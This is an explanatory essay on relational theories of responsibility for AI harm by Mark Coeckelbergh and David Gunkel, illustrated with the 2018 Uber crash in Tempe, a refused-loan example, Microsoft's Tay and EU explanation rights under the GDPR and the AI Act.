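# Relational approaches to responsibility for AI: Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel

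## Why is it hard to say who is responsible when an AI system does harm?

Philosophers of technology and legal scholars ask who must answer for the harm when an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts with some independence injures a pedestrian, or gives a judge or a bank bad advice about someone. Most accounts of responsibility focus on what the person who acts controlled and knew. A relational approach starts instead from who owes an answer to whom.

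Mark Coeckelbergh (2019), a philosopher in Vienna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that the people who build and use AI owe reasons to the people it affects. David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, examines the usual answers (the people behind the tool, the machine itself, or a network of both) and finds that under each one, someone still has to decide who must answer for the harm. He does not offer a relational theory of responsibility in that paper to replace them. Gunkel's paper appeared online in July 2017 and Coeckelbergh's, which cites it, in October 2019; both were printed in 2020.

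### The crash in Tempe

One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

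The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered and did |
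|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | "Other" (an unknown object), not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans a path around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path, too late to steer around; a one-second hold on braking begins |
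| 0.2 | The hold ends; an alarm sounds and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Full braking at any point in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. The software did not brake partly because of how it predicted movement. It used an object's earlier positions to work out where the object was heading, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, and it kept reclassifying Herzberg. The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

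The rest of the reason is that the software delayed hard braking. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. So when the software detected a hazard that called for very hard braking (more than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g), it held off braking for one second to let the hazard resolve itself or the driver step in. It sounded no alert when the delay began. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

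The NTSB found that the system tracked Herzberg right up to the impact, but failed because it misclassified her and mispredicted her path. Coeckelbergh, who published a month before the investigators finished, writes instead that the software seems to have identified her as a "false positive". Concern about false positives does explain the one-second hold.

Vasquez was looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. According to her phone records, a television show was streaming for the whole trip. But her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone (Newsday, 2023).

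The criminal case took five years to resolve. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighboring county. The county attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons. Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program, according to Fortune (2019). The decision about whether to charge the driver, Vasquez, went back to the first office. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that the prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

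### Control and knowledge

Coeckelbergh starts from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for an act only if they caused it and had enough control over it. The epistemic condition requires that they also knew what they were doing. Aristotle lists several things a person can be ignorant of, including whom they are acting on and what instrument they are using. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have neglected ignorance of the instrument. He assumes that a machine can meet neither condition because it has no free will or awareness, so only people can be responsible.

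The safety driver, Vasquez, seemed to have control of the car. She could have braked or steered at any moment, and the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez did not know that anyone was in the road because she was looking away, and people generally do count that kind of ignorance against a person. But she also had less control than it seems. Summarizing research on how well people monitor automated systems for failures, the NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task." It calls the resulting lapse automation complacency, and the lapse gets worse as the automation gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had given her a job that people in general do badly, and about five months before the crash it had begun to send drivers out without the colleague who used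 to sit beside them.

The engineers had a different kind of control, which they exercised earlier when they chose the one-second hold and the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions. None of them could do anything about the car that night. They, or at least Uber, knew the general risk, since the company trained its drivers on a closed course with motorized dummies to expect jaywalkers, and the drivers met real ones on the road. But nobody knew that the system would switch between classifying a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within about four seconds. The relevant knowledge may also have been divided, with the trainers knowing about jaywalkers and the programmers knowing about discarded positions. Coeckelbergh has this kind of division in mind when he remarks that engineers and managers do not necessarily understand everything the data scientists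 have done.

Uber comes closest to meeting both conditions. It decided to test with one driver per car. It also filmed those drivers, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it used the footage to catch 18 of them breaking its phone policy. Yet supervisors rarely looked at the videos, the company had no safety division, and the NTSB concluded that it had not adequately recognized the risk of complacency. So even Uber lacked some of the relevant knowledge, though it could have acquired it. Whether a company can know anything is also a philosophical problem. Coeckelbergh regards collective responsibility as far more controversial than collective agency, and holds that an organization's responsibility must remain traceable to human beings. That leaves the question of which people at Uber were responsible.

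Arizona had the power to stop Uber's tests, and its governor did so eight days after the crash. Before the crash, the state required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. Uber submitted none, so the transportation department had no safety plan to review and knew little about what it was allowing.

Everyone on this list had some control or knowledge, but no one person had enough of both at the same time.

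### The responsibility gap

Long before Tempe, Andreas Matthias, a programmer who turned to philosophy, argued that machines that learn will produce such cases as a matter of principle, even if Tempe itself could be bad luck combined with bad management. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he writes that the manufacturer or operator of a machine traditionally answers for the consequences of its operation. But when a machine learns, for instance through a neural network (a program that adjusts itself to data), the manufacturer or operator can no longer predict its behavior and so, he argues, cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no one seems to have had enough control or knowledge to be responsible for it. He argues that traditional concepts of responsibility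 cannot bridge this gap.

Matthias's 2004 article took a long time to find readers. The philosopher John Danaher described it to The Irish Times (2023) as "an obscure article in an obscure journal", though by then ChatGPT and similar tools had made it a subject of lively debate. Matthias's emphasis had also moved, from what makers cannot foresee to what powerful makers get away with. He told the paper that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

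The step from "could not predict" to "cannot be responsible" is the easiest to challenge. The owner of a dangerous dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but the neighbors still blame the owner because the owner knew it might bite someone. A Cambridge University Press chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, likewise denies that using autonomous systems necessarily leads to a responsibility gap. A defender of Matthias can answer that everyone knows roughly how dogs cause harm, whereas a learning machine may fail in a way nobody has thought of. The strength of that answer depends on the machine and how well its makers tested it.

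The Tempe crash fits Matthias's description only in part. The exact sequence of classifications was unpredictable, but the risk that the system would at some point misread a pedestrian was foreseeable, and the NTSB treated such failures as ones any developer of an experimental system must expect and plan for. The brakes stayed off because the software worked as its engineers had designed it. Coeckelbergh gives clearer examples of lost control, such as high-frequency trading or a missile defense system that must fire before any human could decide. Even in these cases, though, people have set up the systems to act too fast for anyone to intervene.

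### One person or many

In a case like this, one can keep looking for a person who had control and knowledge. Criminal law took roughly this individualist approach in Tempe. Its merits are that it identifies a responsible person and protects people from punishment for what others did. But in Tempe the search ended with the safety driver, who had less say in how the car worked than people at Uber's headquarters.

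The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. For the Uber crash, Coeckelbergh lists the software developers, the car manufacturer, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian and the regulator, and he adds that "software developers" may itself cover many people. He distinguishes cases where one individual is responsible but nobody can find them from cases where so many people are involved that it makes no sense to hold any one of them responsible. Both difficulties get worse over time, because software passes between teams and companies over years, and a learning system also involves the people who supplied, collected, sold and processed its data. If nobody kept records, these contributors can't be traced.

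Coeckelbergh also speaks of "many things", and the Tempe crash provides an example he does not use. According to the NTSB, the car's factory braking was off because Uber's radars ran on the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not rank competing commands from the two systems. The hazard came from how the two companies' products fitted together, so it is hard to hold either company responsible for it.

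Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *How AI Can Be a Force for Good* (2018), trace the effects of AI to countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, and conclude that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." On this distributed account, everyone who contributed to Herzberg's death shares responsibility for it, in proportions still to be settled.

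Coeckelbergh thinks distributed responsibility is a good conceptual solution to the problem of many hands, but points out that it does not tell anyone how to distribute the responsibility. One may not know all the contributions, and the shares need not be equal. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began to post racist messages in 2016, some analysts put the responsibility mainly on its designers, its developers and those who decided to release it, and much less on the users who had provoked it. Coeckelbergh does not find that division obvious. The parties also have reasons to misdescribe their own part. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such interaction.

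Even after a careful inquiry, the NTSB ranked the causes of the crash without assigning shares of responsibility. It named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB does not determine fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

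### Responsible for, responsible to

The individualist and distributed accounts differ on who is responsible *for* the crash, but neither addresses whom the responsible parties are responsible *to*. A babysitter, for example, is responsible for a child and responsible to the child's parents, who may ask what happened even when the babysitter did nothing wrong. Coeckelbergh takes the question of whom one is responsible to from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's work on criminal responsibility, and thinks that standard accounts of responsibility for technology often overlook it.

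In Tempe, Polk's letter dealt with the first question only for Uber's criminal liability. She wrote it to another prosecutor and did not explain her conclusion. Herzberg's family received a settlement from Uber, but a settlement does not in itself oblige anyone to tell them why the car did not brake. On Coeckelbergh's view, the people who built and ran the car also owed them that explanation.

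## How does Coeckelbergh argue that people who use AI owe answers to those it affects?

Coeckelbergh assumes, without defending the claim, that only people can be responsible. He leaves open whether machines cannot be responsible because of what they are or only because of social convention. He calls technologies "a-responsible", meaning that neither "responsible" nor "irresponsible" applies to them. He still accepts that AI systems can act and decide in some sense, that what they do can matter morally, and that advanced ones may look like responsible agents.

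From this he infers that the only option is to make humans responsible for what AI does. But ruling out machines does not show that humans can be responsible, since it may be that nobody is, as Matthias feared. Coeckelbergh partly concedes this when he says it remains open whether people can always take responsibility, and which people.

His main conclusion hardly depends on the assumption. Even if a credit-scoring program could be responsible for its advice, the bank that followed the advice would still owe an explanation. The assumption matters more for his further claim that only people can really give reasons, so they can't leave it to a machine to answer for them.

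### Many hands, many things

When many people share responsibility for an AI system, it can be unclear how much each of them bears. Coeckelbergh adds that one must also know who did what *when*. Air accident investigators try to reconstruct this for a flight, but it is harder for software, whose purpose can change over time. A face recognition program written for medical use may end up with the police. Its programmers contributed to whatever the police do with it, though they may never have imagined that use. Someone who neglects maintenance years later contributes too. Coeckelbergh therefore supports traceability, which means keeping records that let others follow this history.

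The "many things" in the history matter as much as the many hands. Coeckelbergh's example is Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, reportedly after a sensor malfunctioned. Finding out who is responsible for such a crash requires knowing who built and maintained the sensor, who wrote the software that used its readings, and who was supposed to make sure the two worked together. It may not be clear that "the AI" was at fault, since the trouble can start in an ordinary component or in a connection between components.

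Courts routinely divide fault among several parties with incomplete evidence and no formula, as a defender of distributed responsibility could fairly point out. But courts can do this because they have rules about what counts as fault and powers to make people hand over evidence, which the idea of shared responsibility does not provide on its own.

### Not knowing one's instrument

Aristotle's remark about ignorance of the instrument applies especially to machine learning. Experts programmed older AI systems as decision trees whose steps anyone could follow. The developers of a machine-learning system know in general how it works, but they often cannot tell how it reached a particular recommendation about someone. A judge who gives someone a longer sentence because of such a recommendation therefore does not, in a sense, know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh calls this at least overreliance,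 and possibly an attempt to offload responsibility.

Users and developers may also not know how their AI affects others. A bank may not realize that its program turns people down because of the neighborhood they live in, and the developer of a trading algorithm may never hear about the people whose food it made more expensive. Coeckelbergh does not think blaming users and developers is enough, and he wants education and organizations to change so that people can learn about these effects. He also grants that an algorithm may be less biased than the human expert it assists.

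But people responsibly use instruments they do not understand. A doctor may prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody knows if good trials show that it works, and a judge with strong evidence of a program's accuracy could justify using it in the same way. Coeckelbergh asks only for "sufficient" knowledge of the instrument and does not specify how much that is. If a good track record is sufficient, opacity alone does not make the judge irresponsible, although the defendant still does not know why the program rated him a danger.

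### Two justifications for explainability

The usual case for explainability is that agents, the people who use AI, cannot act responsibly with a system they do not understand. Coeckelbergh adds that the responsibility patient, the person affected by a decision, has a claim to reasons. That person may ask "Why?", and whoever made the decision should be able to answer. Coeckelbergh regards this relation between agent and patient as ethically primary. Technical methods for making AI more transparent are a means to it, because they give people something to base their answers on.

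To explain why being affected entitles someone to an answer, Coeckelbergh appeals briefly to respect for human beings as social as well as autonomous. This explanation is incomplete, because people constantly affect each other without owing reasons. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal, for example, affects the other person a great deal but may decline to explain. Coeckelbergh also writes that the patient asks "rightfully and reasonably", but this presupposes the entitlement.

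*Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (2020), which Coeckelbergh wrote with a Vienna colleague, Janina Loh, helps fill this gap. It divides the traditional responsibility relation into five parts and illustrates them with the theft of a book. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to a refused loan.

| Part of the relation | A stolen book | A refused loan |
|---|---|---|
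| Subject (who is responsible) | The thief | The bank or its loan officer |
| Object (for what) | The theft | The refusal |
| Authority (who calls the subject to account) | The judge | A regulator or court |
| Addressee (whom the matter affects) | The book's owner | The applicant |
| Criteria (by what standard) | The criminal code | Lending and data protection law |

They consider the addressee the most underestimated of the five. Without an owner who has lost a book, they argue, there would be no reason to hold the thief to account. But in their example the thief answers to the judge for what he did to the owner. Coeckelbergh's responsibility patient both suffers the act and asks the question. Merging the two roles makes the patient's claim look stronger than it often is, because an applicant with no regulator or court behind him can ask the bank for its reasons and get no reply. The criteria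 also suggest, though he does not say so, that a person can demand reasons only when some standard governs the decision, as one does for lending but not for marriage proposals.

### A refused loan

Suppose a loan officer turns down an applicant because a machine-learning program recommends it, and the program shows her only the word "refuse". She fails both to know what she is doing and to give the applicant an explanation.

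Now suppose the bank's analysts test the program on thousands of past loans and check whether it penalizes particular neighborhoods. They also give the officer a breakdown of each recommendation, which shows that this applicant lost most points for a missed payment two years ago. The officer, who is the agent, now has the knowledge she needs. She finds the missed payment a sensible ground and refuses the loan. But the bank's letter to the applicant, who is the patient, says only that his application "did not meet our lending criteria", so his claim to reasons is still unmet even though the bank has an explanation it could give him.

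This can be more than a courtesy. The missed payment may belong to someone else with the same name, which the applicant would have seen at once but the officer had no way of noticing.

A skeptic could rightly object that the bank's fault here is simply its silence, which more transparent AI would not cure. The case is different if the bank's program predicts defaults very accurately but nobody can tell what drove any single score. The officer could argue, like the doctor with the drug, that she knows enough to rely on it. But the applicant wants to know about his own case, and figures about thousands of other people don't explain it. His claim to an answer is then a reason to want a more transparent program, even if the officer's need to know is not. Coeckelbergh would probably reply that this officer doesn't know what she is doing either. On his strict view of what agents must know, the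 two justifications nearly always support the same demands, so the claim of the person affected matters most as a separate reason for readers who are less strict than he is.

### How much explanation, and how fast

The officer does not have to recite the program's calculations. Coeckelbergh draws on research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found that people rarely give or expect a complete chain of causes. They select what seems relevant and fit it to what they think the listener believes. So Coeckelbergh would probably ask no more of people who use AI than of anyone else. He thinks people can give adequate answers if and only if two conditions hold. The system must be transparent enough for one person to explain something to another, and the people who use it must be willing, able and educated enough to imagine what those affected may ask. The bank with the accurate but opaque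 program fails the first condition, and the bank with the evasive letter fails the second. He suggests asking the people affected what kind of explanation they need.

A party with something to hide can also select which reasons to give. A bank that turned someone down for five reasons, for example, may mention only the most respectable one. Coeckelbergh raises this danger when he discusses accidents, but not at this point in his argument.

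Coeckelbergh also asks whether explanations are the same as reasons, but then treats them alike even though they differ. "People with your record default more often" explains why the program gave the applicant a low score. The applicant can accept that explanation and still ask why other people's defaults justify refusing him. Only someone prepared to defend the bank's policy can answer that question, which supports Coeckelbergh's view that the answer has to come from a person.

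Some automated systems, such as those used in missile defense or high-frequency trading, act too fast for anyone to question them first. Coeckelbergh writes that in these cases "the 'Why?' always comes too late", and that society should consider whether to allow such systems at all. A trading firm can still explain itself the next morning, but it can only give reasons for switching the system on, because no one had reasons for the particular trade. If those reasons are a good enough answer, speed is no special problem, and the firm need only be able to defend its general policy. But if the people affected may demand reasons for the particular act, speed counts against the system itself. Coeckelbergh leans toward this stricter view but asks for public reflection rather than a ban.

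### Animals, whole societies and tragedy

Coeckelbergh says responsibility patients can include animals, and notes that some philosophers would add machines. But explanation takes place between humans, who can ask for it and understand it, so a person has to ask on an animal's behalf. At the end of the paper he wants AI experts to explain themselves to "human and nonhuman moral patients", which is consistent with this only if human representatives receive the explanation for the nonhuman ones.

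Coeckelbergh and Loh explore a more radical version. They borrow the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas's idea that responsibility begins with another being's demand on me, before anyone asks what capacities I have. Levinas calls this demand the "face". They also borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that things, too, can have concerns, which humans must voice for them. On this view, "I am responsible" because I am the one who faces the demand, so nobody has to search for the responsible party.

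That leaves the problem of many hands unsolved. If every engineer and manager at Uber had felt personally called to respond to Elaine Herzberg's family, the family would still not have known which of them could explain the braking. And an applicant who gets his refusal from a website faces no person. Coeckelbergh and Loh recognize part of this difficulty, admitting that the account does not scale easily to global or collective cases and asking whether a "face" can appear through technology at all. They write that they aimed to explore the approach more than to defend it.

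Collective cases are also a problem for the 2019 paper's argument. Suppose an AI system trained on text from the web picks up a gender bias that runs through the English language. Coeckelbergh suggests that the whole community of English speakers, past and present, may then be responsible, and would be both agents and patients. He admits that it is unclear what this means, and it is hard to see who would owe answers to whom.

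Coeckelbergh says that responsibility for AI is sometimes limited and has a tragic side, because histories and institutions that nobody fully controls shape what the technology does. Humanity may never get rid of unjust bias, and a self-driving car may face a dilemma with no right answer. He does not accept this as an excuse, because people can still correct some of the bias in a particular system, and developers can discuss the dilemmas in public before the cars are on the road.

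### From giving reasons to making sense

In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Coeckelbergh (2021) used the term "relational responsibility" for the patient's side of responsibility, which concerns the people affected, and treated it as an aspect of moral responsibility. He also considered power, asking who gets to raise the question of responsibility and whom it leaves out. People cannot act responsibly if their company or government overpowers them. Power also matters in the loan example. A loan officer may understand the refusal and want to explain it but work for a bank that forbids her to, so the condition that people be "willing" to answer has to apply to the bank.

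The paper's main addition is narrative responsibility, the task of making sense of events by telling a story about them. After an airplane crash that kills more than 300 people, the bereaved may be unable to make sense of it even when investigators have established the causes and courts have settled the blame. Coeckelbergh accepts that AI helps shape such stories. A health app, for instance, influences how its users see their own lives. But he insists that the task stays with humans, because only they have experiences to make sense of. If people don't do it themselves, technology companies and governments may write their stories for them.

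This is a different kind of responsibility from the one in the earlier paper. People have it mainly to themselves and their communities, and Coeckelbergh writes that others cannot really demand it or blame anyone for neglecting it. It is therefore less useful than the claim to reasons for someone who wants an answer from a bank, but it does explain why a correct answer can leave the person who receives it dissatisfied.

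### The right to an explanation in EU law

In 2019 Coeckelbergh suggested the law should give people a right of explanation. He thought the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave them only a right to information, for example that a company was using AI. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since interpreted the GDPR as giving people more than that.

The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), resembles the refused loan on a smaller scale. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and another court then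 asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which summarizes the judgment of February 27, 2025, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may help to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to an authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

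This is close to Coeckelbergh's view that an explanation should suit the person who receives it and need not reveal the whole system. But the CJEU wants the customer to be able to understand and challenge the decision, while Coeckelbergh thinks people owe her reasons because the decision affects her, whether or not she has anything to challenge. The ruling also concerns what the explanation contains, so a company could presumably comply by having a program write it, which would not satisfy Coeckelbergh.

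The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk), people can ask an organization that uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include credit scoring. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR comes first. But Article 86 covers decisions that an organization takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

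Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, as Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) had announced, but it is less certain whether anyone can rely on it yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed a large part of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, as the official text on EUR-Lex explains. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows that Article 86 was not postponed, but that the rules classifying systems such as credit scoring as high-risk were, until December 2, 2027. A bank could therefore argue that until then no credit-scoring system is legally "high-risk" and that it owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could answer that lawmakers listed exactly what they were postponing and did not include this right. Neither the article that sets the dates nor the official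 reasons for the delay settles the point.

The consumer organization BEUC had asked for official guidelines before the postponement. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that without them Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons whenever they refuse to explain. For now, someone who is refused a contract because of an automated credit score is safer relying on the GDPR right that the Austrian customer used.

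## What does Gunkel find wrong with the usual answers, and how does he differ from Coeckelbergh?

Coeckelbergh assumes that only people can be responsible. Gunkel asks why that seems obvious, and whether it still holds when machines stop behaving like tools. He calls his paper critical rather than normative. He wants to diagnose the usual answers, and says he will have succeeded if readers leave with more and better questions.

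Gunkel takes his idea of responsibility from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who traced the word to the verb "to respond". On this view, whoever is responsible for what a robot does must be able to answer for it. This is close to Coeckelbergh's answerability, but Gunkel focuses on who can answer and says little about who may ask.

### Technology as a tool

Most people's answer rests on the instrumental theory of technology, which holds that every technology is a tool, so humans are always responsible for what it does. Gunkel draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described the common view of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. On this view, a corkscrew and a computer differ only in complexity. Deborah Johnson, whose textbook shaped the field of computer ethics, holds that computers will remain products of human behavior and decisions, however independently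 they come to act.

Gunkel finds two arguments behind the theory. One is that a machine does only what people have made it do. Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. The other is that blaming machines lets people escape responsibility. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned against using computers as scapegoats, as when a bank clerk blames an error on the computer and nobody investigates further. Gunkel grants that the theory has worked well for some 2,500 years and still suits lawn mowers and telephones.

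### Where the theory strains

Gunkel uses Karl Marx's distinction between a tool, which a worker holds, and a machine, which does what the worker used to do with the tool. A self-driving car is a machine in this sense, because it replaces the driver rather than the car. Gunkel points out that in February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver", since nobody inside the car could drive it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regulator was interpreting a definition in vehicle safety standards, which does not make the software responsible for a crash.

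Lovelace's argument is harder to apply to systems that learn. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. It had learned partly by playing against itself, and one of its creators, Thore Graepel, said the team had "no idea what moves it will come up with". Most press reports credited the victory to AlphaGo, and a published ranking listed it as the second-best player in the world. Still, the team's ignorance was limited, since they knew that AlphaGo would do nothing but play Go.

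Microsoft could not fully predict what its chatbot Tay would say, because Tay learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other networks. Microsoft first blamed Tay's racist messages on a "coordinated effort by some users" to abuse the program. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized for the "hurtful tweets from Tay", which he said did not represent the company. Gunkel reads the first response as blaming the public. He compares the second to a parent's apology for a badly behaved teenager, because he thinks Microsoft admitted only that it had failed to foresee what Tay would do. But a company can fairly be held responsible for failing to foresee an obvious danger. If Microsoft should have known what Twitter users would teach a chatbot, Lee admitted to a more serious fault than Gunkel allows.

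Gunkel denies that AlphaGo or Tay is a moral agent, because neither can respond. Anyone who asked AlphaGo about its moves would have got no reply, so its programmers and other observers had to explain them. This reason is weaker now that chatbots readily explain what they have done, whether or not the explanation is true. To keep Gunkel's conclusion, one has to say what answering involves beyond producing an answer, such as having to make amends when the answer is bad.

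His last example is Jibo, a "family robot" that the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal presented in a 2014 video. The video contrasts a car, a house and a toothbrush, which are mere things, with the people in a family photograph, and places Jibo "somewhere in between". Gunkel compares it to the family dog. He claims only that people respond to Jibo as more than a tool, not that it is a moral agent or a moral patient (a being whose treatment matters for its own sake). He cites experiments in which people felt empathy for robots even though they knew the robots were machines.

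With Tay, people wanted to know who should answer for what the machine did, whereas with Jibo they may wonder whether they owe the machine anything. Gunkel discusses both questions under the heading of responsibility, but answering one does not settle the other. For example, people owe a baby a great deal even though the baby is not responsible for what it does.

### Three ways to respond

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would keep the instrumental theory. She says, in a deliberately provocative phrase, that robots should be slaves, by which she means property whose makers and owners are responsible for everything it does. Gunkel sees the appeal of her position because it is clear and fits existing law, which can already hold a manufacturer liable for a bad design or an operator for malpractice.

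He also sees two drawbacks. The first is that if Microsoft's engineers had been answerable for Tay's messages, the company might have hesitated to release it. Gunkel concedes that such caution could be good, as it is with new drugs, and it is hard to see what the public would have lost without Tay. The second is the effect on people of treating sociable robots as slaves. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their units' robots names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them. Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it damages how people treat each other, and Gunkel fears a similar effect here. His evidence shows that people grow attached to robots, but not that mistreating a robot makes anyone crueler to people.

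Others want to build machines that follow moral rules. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen predicted that a computer acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe, and proposed designing machines that can handle moral situations. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson suggested that computers might follow an ethical theory better than most people, who reason inconsistently. The machines would not need to be conscious. Gunkel compares them to corporations, which the law treats as persons because doing so is useful. He thinks this approach respects the intuition that whatever makes a decision should be accountable for it, and it also limits what machines may do.

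But it would force people to rethink their own special place in morality, and a machine that follows rules may not be a responsible agent. Gunkel borrows Coeckelbergh's earlier warning about "psychopathic robots", which behave correctly without compassion or care. The roboticist Ronald Arkin counts the lack of emotion as an advantage in a robot soldier. Even if Arkin is right that such a robot would break the laws of war less often, it would still be unclear who must answer when it does break them.

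The remaining response is to share responsibility across people and machines. F. Allan Hanson calls his version extended agency. Borrowing from Bruno Latour, he treats the agent as a changing combination of people and things engaged in an activity, who share moral agency. He thinks it unwise, for now, to hold machines responsible on their own. Johnson insists that computers are not moral agents, but she thinks a computer's actions involve the intentions of the designer, the system and the user. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek wants ethics to study humans and technologies in association.

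Gunkel credits this approach with describing how people actually act. He mentions a study of 100 shipping accidents in which the causes were so numerous and the information so scattered that the people involved could rarely have foreseen what happened. Hanson also hopes that people who see how much they depend on other people and things will take better care of them.

Gunkel's main objection to distributing responsibility across a network is that someone has to decide which part belongs to the machine and which to everyone else, and who or what in the network was only an instrument. Coeckelbergh objects that distributed responsibility provides no method for setting the shares. Gunkel adds that whoever sets them has to answer for doing so.

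Members of a network can also use it to escape blame. At the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, subordinates passed responsibility up the chain of command by saying they had only followed orders. When American guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, senior officials passed it down by blaming a "few bad apples" in the ranks. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had bundled and resold mortgages in such complicated ways that, Gunkel writes, nobody could identify anyone as responsible for the collapse.

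These cases show how people in large organizations avoid blame, and none of them depends on a machine that acts by itself. Hanson could reply that his theory handles them no worse than any other. The judges at Nuremberg did reject the excuse of superior orders. But it took a tribunal from outside the chain of command to do that, which supports Gunkel's claim that someone has to decide. A machine also gives everyone in the network one more thing to blame, as when Microsoft apologized for tweets "from Tay".

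### Answering for the decision

Gunkel does not choose among the three responses. He argues that whichever one people adopt, they are deciding who or what counts as a moral subject, and they are responsible for that decision too. A regulator that calls software a driver could have decided otherwise, and its decision affects who is held responsible after a crash.

People have to judge whether a machine has the understanding and freedom that responsibility requires, and others can ask them to defend that judgment, as a patient can ask a doctor to defend a diagnosis. This holds even if one objects that the answer is a fact nobody gets to decide. A more serious objection is that Gunkel offers no standard for deciding well. He tells someone injured by a robot that lawmakers must answer for their rules, but not which rules to ask for.

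Coeckelbergh cites Gunkel's paper for the idea of distributing responsibility across humans and machines, then writes, "I will not follow these routes here." The citation could mislead readers, since Gunkel both describes and criticizes that idea. Coeckelbergh is closer to Bryson on who can be responsible, though he denies that technology is merely an instrument. Gunkel could fairly reply that leaving machines out is also a decision someone must defend. Coeckelbergh could answer that Gunkel leaves out the people harmed. When Gunkel discusses Tay, he asks who was to blame for its messages, but not what Microsoft owed the people those messages insulted.

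### The view of moral status they share

The two philosophers are allies in their work on moral status, which concerns whose treatment matters rather than who must answer for harm. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) contrast their view with what they call the properties approach, in which people choose a property that is enough for moral status, such as the capacity to suffer, then check whether a given being has it. They object that nobody can be sure which property matters or whether another being has it, least of all when that being is an unfamiliar machine.

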